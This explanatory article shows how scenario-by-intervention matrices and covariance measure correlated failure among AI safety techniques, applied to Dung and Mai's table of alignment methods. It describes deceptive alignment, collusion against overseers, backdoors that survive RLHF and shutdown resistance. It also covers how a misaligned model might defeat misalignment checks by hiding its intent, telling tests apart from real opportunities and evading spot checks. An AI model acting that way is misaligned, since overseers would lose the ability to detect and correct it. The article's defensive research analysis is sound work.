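# Scenario-by-intervention matrices for measuring correlation among AI safety bets

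## What a scenario-by-intervention matrix is and how correlation is read from it

A scenario-by-intervention matrix is a table for comparing ways of reducing a risk when nobody knows which version of the risk is real. Each row is an intervention, which in AI safety may be a training technique, a research agenda, a law or a company's whole strategy. Each column is a scenario, which is either a possible state of the world or a threat model, an account of how AI causes a catastrophe. One possible state of the world is that alignment, making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, is easy. The score in each cell is how well the intervention works, or how likely it is to fail, if that scenario holds. Many tables contain only these scores, but fuller ones also give each column a weight, the probability that its scenario is the true one, and the weights add up to 1.

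Government planners use tables like this in an exercise called wind tunnelling. A British government template, *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024), sets four policy options against four scenarios and has users mark each cell "Robust", "Modify" or "Will not work". It has no place for weights. AI developers reason similarly, though they don't always draw the table. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* describes a research programme that tries to cover a wide range of scenarios, from those where safety is easy to achieve to those where it is extremely difficult.

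Scoring each column separately shows where an intervention fails, which an average hides. Two interventions may each have an even chance of working, but whether they would fail in the same scenarios or in different ones can make a large difference to anyone who backs both.

### Why a funder needs the chance that everything fails

Suppose a foundation funds several measures, any one of which would prevent a catastrophe if it worked. Engineers call this defence in depth. The protections are redundant, so safety survives if some of them fail. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, explain it with the "Swiss cheese" picture from accident research, in which each protection is a slice with holes and an accident normally gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up.

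Dung and Mai use an example to show how much the overall risk depends on whether techniques fail together. A single technique that fails with probability 0.01 leaves a risk of 0.01. Ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 leave a risk of one in ten billion if their failures are independent. If the same ten always fail together, the risk is 0.1, and the foundation would have done better with the single technique. Dung and Mai conclude that a technique whose failures are less correlated with the rest has disproportionate value, and that research should often favour it over a technique that fails less often but fails alongside the others.

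Some donors doubt that correlation should affect funding at all. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy spreads its money over several worldviews, but in explaining why, it concedes that a funder who simply maximises expected impact has a case for putting everything behind its best guess. A commenter on *Uncorrelated Bets*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that argues for diversified philanthropy by analogy with investing, similarly objects that donors should just take the bets with the highest expected value because most charitable benefits, unlike investment returns, don't compound.

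The objection is right for benefits that add up. If one charity treats malaria and another treats cataracts, the expected total benefit is the sum of the two expected benefits, whatever the correlation between them. Redundant protections against a single catastrophe combine differently. The probability of disaster is the probability that they all fail, so correlation changes the expected value, and even a risk-neutral funder has to take it into account.

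Positive correlation helps rather than hurts when a plan needs every part to work. If an oversight method is useless without a tool for reading a model's internal workings, the funder wants both to succeed in the same scenarios. One therefore has to decide whether the rows of a matrix are substitutes or parts of the same plan before interpreting their correlation. The calculations below treat them as substitutes.

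### The covariance formula

*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) illustrates correlated failure with an emergency cooling system that has two similar pumps, either of which is enough. An operator sees that one pump has failed to start. This is some evidence that conditions are stressful for pumps of this type, so the second pump is now more likely to fail too. If the pumps failed independently, the first failure would not change the probability of the second. The failures are correlated because both pumps face the same varying conditions, not because one failure causes the other.

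The matrix turns this into a calculation. Let a(s) be the probability that intervention A fails if scenario s holds, b(s) the same for B, and w(s) the weight of the scenario. Assume for now that within any one scenario the two failures are independent. Then in scenario s both fail with probability a(s) × b(s), and the overall probability is the weighted average of those products:

P(both fail) = Σ w(s) × a(s) × b(s) = E[ab]

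Here E stands for an average over the columns, using the weights. The covariance of two quantities is, by definition, the average of their product minus the product of their averages: Cov(a, b) = E[ab] − E[a]E[b]. Substituting gives the central formula:

P(both fail) = E[a]E[b] + Cov(a, b)

The first term is the answer if A and B are independent. The second corrects for dependence, and is positive if A and B tend to be weak in the same scenarios and negative if each tends to be strong where the other is weak. Littlewood derives the formula for hardware that operates in varying "environments", extending a model of software reliability from Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*.

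In a small example with invented numbers, alignment is either easy or hard, and each scenario has weight 0.5. Interventions A and B might be two ways of training a model on human feedback, which work well if alignment is easy. C might be a moratorium that governments would agree to only after alarming evidence, so it works mainly if alignment is hard.

| Intervention | Chance of failure if alignment is easy | Chance of failure if alignment is hard | Average |
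| - | - | - | - |
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Each of the three interventions fails with an average probability of 0.5, so any pair would fail together with probability 0.25 if failures were independent. A and B both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 in the easy world and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 in the hard one, which averages to 0.41. A and C both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in either world, so their average is also 0.09. Subtracting 0.25 from each average gives a covariance of +0.16 for A and B and −0.16 for A and C.

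Littlewood's pump reasoning gives the same figures. If A fails, the probability that alignment is hard rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so B's chance of failing rises from 0.5 to 0.82 and C's falls to 0.18.

Adding more measures like A helps surprisingly little. If their failures were independent, ten of them would all fail with a probability of about 0.001. With these scores, the probability is about 0.17. Nearly all of that comes from the hard world, where each measure fails with a probability of 0.9 and all ten fail with a probability of about 0.35.

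With three or more interventions, pairwise covariances no longer determine the probability that all of them fail together. In an example with four equally likely scenarios, A fails in the first and second, B in the first and third, and C in the first and fourth, and each always works in the others. Every pair fails together a quarter of the time, as independence predicts, so every covariance is zero. But all three also fail together a quarter of the time, twice the 0.125 that independence predicts, because they all fail in the first scenario. A grid of pairwise correlations would not show this. The safe procedure is to multiply the failure probabilities down each column for the whole portfolio, then average the results across scenarios.

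The calculation also requires that exactly one column be true. Threat models often don't meet this requirement, because one AI system may deceive its developers in the same year that a criminal misuses another. Each column then has to be a combination of threats. The probabilities of those threats may depend on one another, and a forecasting method called cross-impact analysis accounts for this dependence.

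Engineers can sometimes fill such a table from records. Littlewood illustrates this with hypothetical data on 20 demands made on a system with two types of component, using the counts to estimate how often each environment occurs and how often each type fails in it. A pair with one component of each type has an estimated failure probability of 0.066, compared with 0.091 and 0.076 for pairs of a single type. Mixing the types lowers the failure probability, but it remains well above the 0.029 that independence would give. AI safety has no comparable record of catastrophes averted and not averted, so the scores and weights in its matrices are mostly judgements.

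### Score correlation and failure correlation

"Correlation" can mean two different numbers here. Score correlation measures how closely two rows rise and fall together across the columns. In the example, it is +1 for A and B, whose rows are identical, and −1 for A and C, whose rows are mirror images. It equals the covariance divided by the product of the two rows' standard deviations, which here is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

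Failure correlation concerns the events themselves. Each intervention in the end either fails or does not, and the question is how far the failures coincide. The usual measure is the phi coefficient, which *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), an experiment on programs that AI agents wrote, applies to pairs of failure records. It is 1 if two programs fail on exactly the same inputs, near 0 if their failures overlap little, and negative if one tends to succeed where the other fails. For a matrix, with p and q as the average failure probabilities of the two interventions, it comes to:

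failure correlation = Cov(a, b) ÷ √( p(1 − p) × q(1 − q) )

In the example the denominator is 0.25, so the failure correlation is +0.64 for A and B and −0.64 for A and C. These correlations are weaker than the score correlations because a scenario does not fully determine whether an intervention works. Even in the hard world, A has a one-in-ten chance of working, and under the assumption of independence within scenarios, that chance does not depend on whether B works. The two measures agree only when every score is 0 or 1.

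Score correlation and failure correlation can differ greatly. If the scores of A and B change to 0.45 in the easy world and 0.55 in the hard one, their score correlation is still a perfect +1, but their failure correlation is 0.01. They fail together with probability 0.2525, so they are practically independent. Score correlation measures the pattern of scores across a row but not how much they vary.

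Many matrices contain words or ranks instead of probabilities. An analyst can code "Robust", "Modify" and "Will not work" as 1, 2 and 3, correlate the rows, and find clusters of interventions with similar rows. But this doesn't give the probability that the interventions fail together. Calculating that requires estimates of how often an intervention marked "Modify" would fail and how likely each scenario is.

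### Robustness is not diversification

An intervention R that fails with probability 0.5 in both worlds has zero covariance with A, B, C and any other intervention, because its row is constant. Its score correlation is undefined, since the calculation would divide by R's spread, which is zero. R and A fail together with probability 0.25, the same as if their failures were independent.

R contributes only its own reliability. Its zero covariance with the other interventions does not make it a good diversifier, since an intervention that fails 95% of the time in every column also has zero covariance with everything. Robustness means performing acceptably across many scenarios and is a property of a single row, whereas diversification is a relation between rows. Interventions that are not robust can therefore still diversify each other. A and C each nearly always fail in one of the two worlds,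 but together they fail only 9% of the time whichever world is real, so the pair is robust. To match C as a partner for A, a constant-score intervention would have to fail only 18% of the time, although C on its own fails half the time.

A less correlated backup can be the worse choice if it is also less reliable. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes a manager who has the best available method for writing a safety program and wants a second program as a backup. A very different method may produce errors in very different places but be so much worse that two programs written with the first method would make a safer pair. The same holds in the easy/hard example. Suppose D fails with probability 0.01 in the easy world and 0.05 in the hard one. Its score correlation with A is +1, the worst possible, but A and D fail together only 2.3% of the time,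 compared with 9% for A and C. Dung and Mai are therefore right to qualify their advice to prefer the less correlated technique with "often".

The weights matter as much. A and C fail together with probability 0.09 whatever the weight on the hard world, because the product is the same in both columns. The probability that A and B fail together rises with that weight and reaches 0.09 when the weight is 0.1. So a funder who thinks the chance of hard alignment is above 10% should pair A with C, and one who thinks it is below 10% should pair A with B, even though the scores of A and B are perfectly correlated. At exactly 10% the two pairs are equally safe, although the failure correlation is +0.39 for A and B and −0.39 for A and C. Two people could therefore agree on every cell and still back different portfolios. Littlewood sees an advantage in how this kind of model separates evidence about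 components from evidence about environments, since one can change the weights without changing the scores.

### Coverage is a separate question

A matrix has full coverage if at least one intervention addresses each scenario. Checking this is the natural first use of a matrix, since it only requires looking for columns with no good entry. The Future of Life Institute's *Portfolio approach to AI safety research* (2017) uses similar reasoning to value one research group because it works from a combination of assumptions that nobody else explores.

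A portfolio can have full coverage and positive correlation. Two measures that each fail 10% of the time in the easy world and 40% in the hard one both offer some protection in each world, but they fail together more often than independence predicts. The opposite case, negative correlation with a gap in coverage, is more dangerous because the correlation can hide the gap. Suppose the easy/hard table gains a third scenario, with weight 0.2, in which both A and C are certain to fail, and the first two scenarios have weight 0.4 each. A and C now fail together with probability 0.272. Each fails 60% of the time on average, so independence would predict 0.36, and the failure correlation is about −0.37. Judged by that correlation alone, the pair looks well diversified, but neither measure works in the third scenario, which accounts for nearly three quarters of the joint failure probability.

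### When failures also depend on each other within a scenario

The formula assumes that A and B fail independently within each scenario, which is often doubtful. Both measures may rely on the same monitoring model or the same team. A column labelled "alignment is hard" may also include both moderately hard and hopeless worlds, in which case A's failure would be evidence that the world is a hopeless one.

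Littlewood and colleagues treat the equivalent problem in software testing, where engineers know how often two programs fail on broad classes of demand but not on each individual demand. The joint failure probability then has three parts:

P(both fail) = E[a]E[b] + Cov(a, b) + average covariance within scenarios

They expect the last part to be positive in most cases, because demands of one class tend to cause similar difficulties for both sets of designers. If so, the simple calculation from the table underestimates joint failure.

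How much worse depends on the scores. In the hard world, A and B each fail with probability 0.9, so the probability that both fail is between 0.8 and 0.9. In the easy world, it is between 0 and 0.1. Overall, A and B fail together with a probability between 0.40 and 0.50. The same reasoning gives a range from 0 to 0.10 for A and C. The ranges do not overlap, so C remains a better partner for A than B, whatever the dependence within each scenario. With the milder scores of 0.45 and 0.55, the range for A and B runs from 0.05 to 0.50. When scores are this close to the middle, the probability of joint failure depends mostly on what happens within each scenario. Splitting a broad scenario into narrower ones helps, provided that somebody can say how the scores differ between them.

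### Assumptions common to every column

The most serious limit is that the matrix cannot show correlation from an assumption that holds in every scenario, however many interventions depend on it, because covariance depends only on differences between scenarios.

Google DeepMind's safety plan is a useful case because it states its assumptions openly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) assumes that AI systems may surpass human abilities, that powerful systems may plausibly arrive by 2030, and that AI may speed up its own development. It also assumes approximate continuity, meaning that general capabilities will not leap far ahead of gradual increases in computing power and research effort. Continuity allows DeepMind to test its methods step by step and to plan only for the next several increases in scale. The plan's first line of defence against misalignment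 is to train the model well. The second is to monitor the model and restrict its access, to prevent severe harm even if the training has failed.

One could score those two lines of defence in a matrix whose columns range from easy to hard alignment. They might well show little correlation, since the second exists to work when the first has failed. But if every column assumes continuity, the matrix omits the scenario in which a sudden jump defeats both. Shah and colleagues themselves think that a single step from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete would very likely bring some major problem they had not foreseen.

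Omitting one unlikely scenario from the matrix can make joint failure look much rarer than it is. Take two measures that each fail with probability 0.1 in every column. Their covariance is zero, and they fail together 1% of the time. Add a column with a weight of only 0.05 in which an assumption behind both measures is false and both fail. Joint failure rises to about 6%, and the failure correlation rises from zero to +0.31. For Dung and Mai's ten independent layers, a column of the same weight in which all ten fail raises the risk from one in ten billion to 5%, and adding more layers that depend on the same assumption cannot bring it below that.

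Finding such assumptions takes a different kind of search from filling in cells. *Uncorrelated Bets* suggests looking at everything a fund supports and asking what belief all of it has in common. Its example is a climate fund at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors. The fund's stated aim is net-zero emissions, which leaves out adaptation, or helping people live with a hotter climate. A commenter from Founders Pledge replied that the fund already looks for bets that become more important when others fail, such as carbon removal if decarbonisation is slow, and that adaptation could be another if good options existed. This only partly addressed the criticism, because the fund had diversified across the ways emission cuts might go wrong, while *Uncorrelated Bets* was questioning the choice to work on emissions.

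The people who draw up the columns usually hold the common belief themselves, so they find it hard to add the missing column and even harder to weight it. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) notes that wind tunnelling needs an existing set of scenarios, and that people are open to confirmation bias when they apply their policies to it. Shah and colleagues recommend separating the red team, which attacks a system's protections to test them, from the people who develop those protections, because the two groups might otherwise share blind spots. The same precaution would make sense for a matrix, with one group choosing the columns and another proposing the rows.

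## Seven alignment techniques scored against seven failure conditions

Leonard Dung of Ruhr University Bochum and Florian Mai of the University of Bonn centre their study on a table of seven alignment techniques and seven conditions under which a technique might fail. They say that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first dedicated study of which AI safety techniques would fail in the same circumstances. The preprint came out in October 2025 and the final version in July 2026, in the proceedings of a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

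Their ten-layer example, in which the risk is 10⁻¹⁰ or 0.1 depending on how the failures are correlated, is an illustration, not a forecast. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) compares alignment with aircraft design, where engineers aim for a catastrophic failure rate below one in a billion per flight-hour. Alignment researchers can't calculate whether they meet such a target, because they have no base rates, the systems keep changing, and nobody has a manageable list of the ways those systems can fail. The table therefore contains no probabilities. Each cell records a judgement about whether a condition threatens a technique.

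### The techniques

All seven techniques are ways to train or design a system to be safe. Dung and Mai leave out monitoring, adversarial testing and governance, although they consider these promising additions because these work so differently from the seven.

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's ratings of a model's outputs. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the ratings, and training steers the first model towards outputs that score well.
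- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces or supplements the human ratings with an AI's, guided by a written set of principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation has a weaker supervisor train a more capable model, in the hope that the student will outperform its teacher. Experiments have found this effect on some tasks but not all.
- In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. It relies on the truth being easier to argue for than a falsehood.
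- Iterated amplification has a person split a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems. A new model learns to reproduce what the person and the helpers achieved together, and the process repeats.
- Representation engineering looks for patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthens or suppresses them.
- Scientist AI is a proposal for a system that explains observations and answers questions, with explicit uncertainty, but does not plan or pursue goals.

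### The failure conditions

Dung and Mai use "failure mode" to mean a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. Engineers use the phrase differently. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes failure mode and effects analysis, which starts from a component and lists the ways it can fail, with the cause and effect of each. In the paper's example, the component is RLHF, the failure mode is that deceptive alignment occurs, and the cause is that training rewards outputs that trick human reviewers. Dung and Mai instead treat deceptive alignment as a condition that several techniques may face, so they can use it as a column in their table. An extended version of the engineering method also ranks failures by severity and probability, which their table does not do.

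The seven conditions are as follows:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the safety tax.
- AI capabilities become extreme, or advance in sudden jumps.
- Strong tendencies towards deceptive alignment, where a model pretends to share its developers' goals, emerge early in its development.
- AI systems are prone to collude with one another against the people overseeing them.
- Somebody creates the conditions for emergent misalignment, by accident or on purpose. In the best-known demonstration, researchers trained models on the narrow task of writing insecure code, and the models then behaved badly in many unrelated areas.
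- Judging whether a task was done well is not much easier than doing it.
- Models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways, for example by behaving well in training and differently elsewhere.

Dung and Mai chose these conditions because they are general, meaning they could affect techniques that have little in common technically. They left out specific conditions, such as falsehoods being easier to argue for than truths, which would undermine debate and little else. General conditions are the right place to look for joint failure, but leaving out the specific ones makes the techniques look more alike than they are.

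### The table

A cross means the condition threatens the technique, a tick means it does not, and a question mark means the answer is unclear. The cells are from the published version and match those in the preprint.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Generalisation |
| - | - | - | - | - | - | - | - |
| RLHF | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
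| RLAIF | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Weak-to-strong | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Debate | ? | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Representation engineering | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Scientist AI | ✗ | ? | ✓ | ? | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Iterated amplification | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |

The first three techniques have ticks for the safety tax because they are cheap and fit into the way companies already build models. RLHF also makes models more useful, so companies would pay for it even if they had no interest in preventing catastrophes. RLHF differs from the next two rows only on collusion. Dung and Mai argue that its training signal comes directly from people, and that no small group of those people has enough influence for a model to collude with them. In RLAIF, the model giving feedback could collude with the model receiving it. RLHF's collusion score is open to dispute, since they also describe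 RLHF as using a reward model, which is an AI system. Changing that score would make all three rows identical.

Debate has a cross for capability because a human has to judge it. Dung and Mai borrow a comparison between humans facing a superintelligence and gorillas facing humans. Gorillas could not reliably judge a debate between people, whatever the format. Debate has a tick for deception because mathematical results show that honest debaters win under idealised assumptions, so a successful debate would expose a deceptive model.

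Representation engineering has a tick for emergent misalignment because other researchers have traced this misalignment to internal patterns associated with "evil" personas, which the technique could suppress. It has a cross for deception because developers apply it after a model has acquired its capabilities, and by then a deceptive model might be able to trick it. It also has a cross for generalisation because training against signs of deception might teach a model to deceive more effectively.

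Scientist AI is the only technique with a tick for generalisation, because it doesn't rely on alignment training. It aims to remove agency, which Dung and Mai consider a precondition for deceptive alignment. But they expect such a system to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so developers would have strong reasons to build something else. Iterated amplification is expensive because a person has to break down every task.

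### What Dung and Mai conclude

Dung and Mai sort the techniques into three groups. RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation require few resources and share almost all their failure conditions. Scientist AI and iterated amplification require many resources but mostly avoid those conditions. Debate and representation engineering require a moderate amount of resources and complement each other.

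The techniques in the cheap group share failures because they all adjust a model after the same kind of pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and all need evaluation to be easier than generation. Adding RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation to RLHF removes none of RLHF's five crosses. Similarly, Dung and Mai cite an experiment in which researchers gave a model a backdoor, a hidden tendency to misbehave when its prompt contains a certain trigger. The researchers found that RLHF, further training on helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training could together fail to remove it.

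*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026), a paper on enforcing policies on generative AI, takes a stricter view of what counts as a layer. It argues that alignment, fine-tuning and unlearning (making a model forget things) may narrow a language model's security gap, but the model is still a single slice in the Swiss cheese picture. Defence in depth needs separate components across the whole application. This view fits the cheap group better than it fits representation engineering, which also modifies the model but has a very different row in the matrix.

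Dung and Mai make three main recommendations based on the table. First, public bodies should consider funding Scientist AI and iterated amplification, since private companies are unlikely to accept the safety tax and risk falling behind. They think Scientist AI is the more tractable of the two because it doesn't depend on human annotations and has no obvious performance ceiling. Second, companies should study how to fit debate into their existing training methods, then add representation engineering. Third, they regard dangerous generalisation as one of the most pressing research areas because it threatens six of the seven techniques. They also want political action to make developers more willing and able to pay for safety, and more caution in development if the techniques turn out to be highly correlated.

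The first two recommendations are difficult to put into practice. RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalisation and representation engineering are easy to combine with current training. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns its capabilities and its alignment together, and Scientist AI needs a new architecture. Most of the techniques that would diversify the first four are therefore the hardest to combine with them. Dung and Mai suggest that some methods may be worth developing as reserves. If resistance to shutdown became a serious problem, for instance, developers could switch to a training method that makes it less likely.

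### Correlations between the rows

Dung and Mai don't report correlations, but one can calculate them by counting each cross as 1 and each tick as 0, giving every column the same weight, and applying the phi coefficient. RLHF has crosses in five of the seven columns, RLAIF in six, and both in five. If their crosses were independent, both would have a cross in about 61% of the columns (5/7 × 6/7), but they do in 71%. Dividing the difference by the product of the two rows' standard deviations gives a correlation of about 0.65. RLAIF and iterated amplification share only one cross, compared with the 1.7 expected under independence, and their correlation is about −0.65.

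The next table covers the techniques whose rows have no question marks. Weak-to-strong generalisation has the same row as RLAIF, so the two have the same correlations with the other techniques.

| Pair | All seven columns | Without the safety-tax column |
| - | - | - |
| RLAIF and weak-to-strong | 1.00 | Undefined |
| RLHF and RLAIF | 0.65 | Undefined |
| RLHF and representation engineering | 0.40 | 0.32 |
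| RLAIF and representation engineering | 0.26 | Undefined |
| Representation engineering and iterated amplification | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| RLHF and iterated amplification | −0.30 | 0.20 |
| RLAIF and iterated amplification | −0.65 | Undefined |

These are correlations between scores. A cross stands for any non-negligible chance of failure, which could be 2% or 90%, so we can infer little from a correlation of 0.65 about how often RLHF and RLAIF would fail together. With only seven columns, one cell can also change a correlation a lot. Debate's correlation with RLAIF would be 0.65 if the question mark in debate's row became a tick, and −0.17 if it became a cross.

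The negative correlations in the table all depend on the safety-tax column. Without it, RLAIF has a cross in every remaining column, so its correlations are undefined and the apparent diversification between RLAIF and iterated amplification disappears. The correlation between RLHF and iterated amplification changes from negative to positive.

The safety tax is a different kind of condition from the other six. If developers reject Scientist AI because its safety tax is too high, the technique fails through lack of use rather than a technical flaw. It is reasonable to count this as a failure, since an unused technique protects nobody, but a technical weakness may call for more research, whereas a high tax may call for subsidies, regulation or public development. Combining both kinds of failure in one correlation makes techniques with low and high safety taxes look like good technical complements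 when they differ mainly in the size of the tax.

Debate and representation engineering are an exception. Their correlation is −0.63 on the six technical columns, so the negative correlation does not come from the safety tax. It comes from one generously scored cell, debate's tick for deception. Representation engineering has technical crosses only for deception and generalisation, and debate fails on generalisation too, so this tick is all that debate adds to the pair. Dung and Mai justify it by what debate can do "if successful". They say something very similar about weak-to-strong generalisation, where a good enough feedback process may prevent deception, but they give that technique a cross. By the same standard, debate would have crosses in all six technical columns and would add nothing to representation engineering.

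### Where the text and the table disagree

Some of the cells contradict the reasoning Dung and Mai give for them. The clearest case is iterated amplification, which has ticks for both deception and collusion. Dung and Mai write that the method could still produce superhuman systems, which may be prone to deception and to collusion between the AI systems working on different subtasks. They also name only debate and Scientist AI as exceptions to the threat from early deceptive alignment. Yet they later describe iterated amplification as one of the techniques with the fewest failure conditions, which matches the table but not their reasoning.

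Following the text gives iterated amplification four crosses instead of two. Its correlation with RLAIF rises from −0.65 to about −0.35, so it looks like a less effective diversifier. Its correlation with RLHF falls from −0.30 to −0.55, even though the two now share two crosses instead of one. This happens because RLHF has a tick for collusion, so the new cross there adds a difference between the rows. A funder who followed the correlation would think the pair had improved, but one more condition now threatens both techniques, and no condition threatens fewer of them than before.

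For Scientist AI, the table has a question mark under capability, but extreme capability is a failure condition according to the text. Agency might emerge by itself in a sufficiently capable system. Even without agency, a superintelligent chatbot could manipulate people into giving it access to tools, or people could misuse it. If we leave out the question marks, Scientist AI and RLAIF have opposite entries in every remaining column and a correlation of −1. Replacing the question mark under capability with a cross, as the text supports, changes the correlation to −0.63.

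The third discrepancy concerns representation engineering. Dung and Mai say it is prone to deception but not to the other failure conditions they list for debate, which include dangerous generalisation. However, their table has a cross for representation engineering on dangerous generalisation, and they call this condition "a key failure mode" when discussing the technique. Debate and representation engineering therefore share at least one serious weakness, which Dung and Mai single out as among the most pressing. Their statement that combining the two prevents "almost all" failure conditions is accurate only if dangerous generalisation is counted as an exception.

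These corrections mostly weaken the case for the alternatives. They don't affect the result for the cheap group, which is the study's best-supported finding. Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". The published version has the same mismatches as the preprint.

### How the columns shape the result

The capability column combines two conditions, a very high level of capability and a sudden jump. According to the text, RLHF is vulnerable to a high level because people cannot judge work far beyond their own abilities, but the speed of progress is "not specially relevant". RLAIF is not obviously vulnerable to a high level, but a jump could leave the model giving feedback much weaker than the one it has to train. Splitting the column in two, with a cross for RLHF under high level and a cross for RLAIF under sudden jump, reduces their correlation from 0.65 to 0.15.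 RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation still have identical rows, because both depend on one generation of AI being capable enough to supervise the next.

The matrix also has no column for a world in which none of the seven conditions holds, where presumably every technique would work. Adding a column of ticks, with the same weight as the others, changes the correlation between RLAIF and iterated amplification from −0.65 to −0.33. If this benign world had more than about 42% of the weight and the other seven shared the rest equally, the correlation would be positive. So the original figure is at best the correlation given that at least one of the seven conditions holds.

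The conditions can also occur together, which is a bigger problem for the table than the missing column. If developers won't accept the safety tax and models also generalise dangerously, nobody builds Scientist AI, and the other six techniques all have a cross for generalisation. Dung and Mai already expect something close to the first condition from private companies. Reading the table one column at a time misses such combinations, because each column has at least one tick. Representation engineering and Scientist AI have no cross in common, so they look like a better pair than debate and representation engineering, but they don't cover both conditions at once. A funder using the table should therefore consider plausible combinations of conditions before counting ticks.

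### When the AI system is an adversary

The calculations so far treat the conditions as circumstances that nobody chooses, like heat that causes a pump in a nuclear plant to fail. A misaligned AI system, however, might deliberately search for weaknesses. Some critics think this makes the study of correlated failures irrelevant, because a capable adversary would make all the defences fail at once, however unrelated their weaknesses were. *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023), a blog post in favour of stacking many imperfect methods, concedes that a sufficiently powerful misaligned system might break them all at once, so that the correlation between their failures "would go to 1".

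The objection is a serious one for the 7-by-7 table, because two of its columns describe things an AI system does, and one system can both deceive its developers and collude with other systems. RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalisation, debate and representation engineering each have a cross for deception, collusion or both. Going by the text, iterated amplification does too, which leaves only Scientist AI without a cross in either column, and it has a question mark for collusion. A deceptive model that colludes with its opponent in a debate could defeat both debate and representation engineering, which look complementary in the table because one has a tick for deception and the other has a tick for collusion.

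Other columns, such as how much companies will pay for safety and whether progress comes in jumps, are harder for an AI system to control. And if training has succeeded, the system won't try to attack the remaining defences. The objection therefore applies mainly to what happens after alignment has failed, and to deceptive models that interfere with their own training.

*The solution to alignment is many not one* gives two reasons why correlation may stay below 1 in practice. First, the AI system doesn't know exactly which defences its developers have in place, and if they are careful, it can't find out without triggering an alarm. Second, many safety measures, such as restricting computing power or memory or making the system short-sighted, also limit its capability, which makes it less able to defeat the other measures. The second reason seems stronger, because limits on capability still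 work if the system knows about them. The first depends on secrecy, which is hard to keep when developers publish much of what they do and models learn from published text.

The most detailed reply is Anthropic's essay *Putting up Bumpers*, which proposes running many largely independent checks for misalignment during and after training, and retraining from an earlier point whenever one finds a problem. It predicts that about half a dozen checks would be enough to stop any model of roughly human-expert ability from subverting all of them at once. To get past them, a model would have to act harmfully without any sign of its intention in its internal activity or written reasoning, distinguish real opportunities from many artificial tests, and evade regular human spot checks of its work.

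Correlation still matters when there is an adversary, because each different check demands another skill from the model. Defences with different weaknesses are therefore worth more than copies of one defence. But the figure of half a dozen is a judgement, and Anthropic proposes testing it by having researchers who know every check try to build a misaligned model that passes them all. This is a stricter test than relying on secrecy. If the researchers succeed, the checks need work, but their failure would be only indirect evidence of safety, because there are many possible misaligned models they didn't try.

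Checks can also start to fail together without any model intending it. Each time developers find a problem, retrain and test again, they apply some selection pressure in favour of models that the checks miss. Anthropic thinks that a full set of excellent checks might survive thousands of rounds, but that a handful of rounds could let a dangerous model through if there are only two or three checks. A table filled in before training starts would not show this, because the failure correlation rises as developers reuse the checks.

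Anthropic limits its argument to early systems with roughly human-level abilities. It accepts that models substantially better than people at reasoning about AI safety might get around the checks in ways no human tester could have anticipated. The objection is much harder to answer for those models, and multiplying the failure probabilities of separate defences could badly underestimate the risk.

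## Research agendas mapped to the problems they address

Dung and Mai compare seven techniques, but researchers are working on dozens of approaches. In 2017, Viktoriya Krakovna proposed comparing approaches by what they assume about future AI. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* classifies them by the problems they might solve. Comparing assumptions is a better way to tell which approaches would fail together, but only the review covers the whole field.

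### Choosing research to cover the assumptions

In her Future of Life Institute post, Krakovna values research for exploring combinations of assumptions nobody else has taken up. Because nobody knows what design, algorithms or objectives advanced AI will have, she wants different teams to start from different guesses, accepting that some of their work will turn out to be useless. She describes four axes along which the guesses vary.

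The assumption Krakovna discusses most is how similar future systems will be to current ones. If a future general AI is based on reinforcement learning, it will probably game its reward in cleverer ways than today's systems do, and today's fixes should partly carry over. Researchers who expect this similarity tend to run experiments on existing systems, while those who don't are more likely to derive safety properties from first principles or look for alternative designs. Krakovna thinks safety researchers in industry assume more similarity than those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation known for theoretical work. She adds that experiments on current systems may teach general lessons even if later systems are different, so researchers who don't expect similarity can still have reason to run them.

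Researchers also differ over how abstract a solution should be. Developers could give an AI system human values by writing down specific ethical constraints or by using a more general procedure for working out what people want. Krakovna suggests doing both. "Breathable air" is obvious and stable enough to specify directly, while "fairness" and "harm" need a more abstract method. If that method also counts air pollution as a harm, breathable air has two protections that work in different ways.

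A related choice is whether to define a concept explicitly or have the system learn it from data. Krakovna illustrates the first approach with a paper that formalised an AI system's impact by breaking the world into about 20 billion variables, and the second with a system that learned to do a backflip from human feedback. She doubts that explicit definitions will work alone, but they can show what a learning method should approximate.

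The last axis is modularity, meaning whether developers train a system as a whole or assemble it from separately trained parts. With separate parts, they can limit what each can do and use some to check others.

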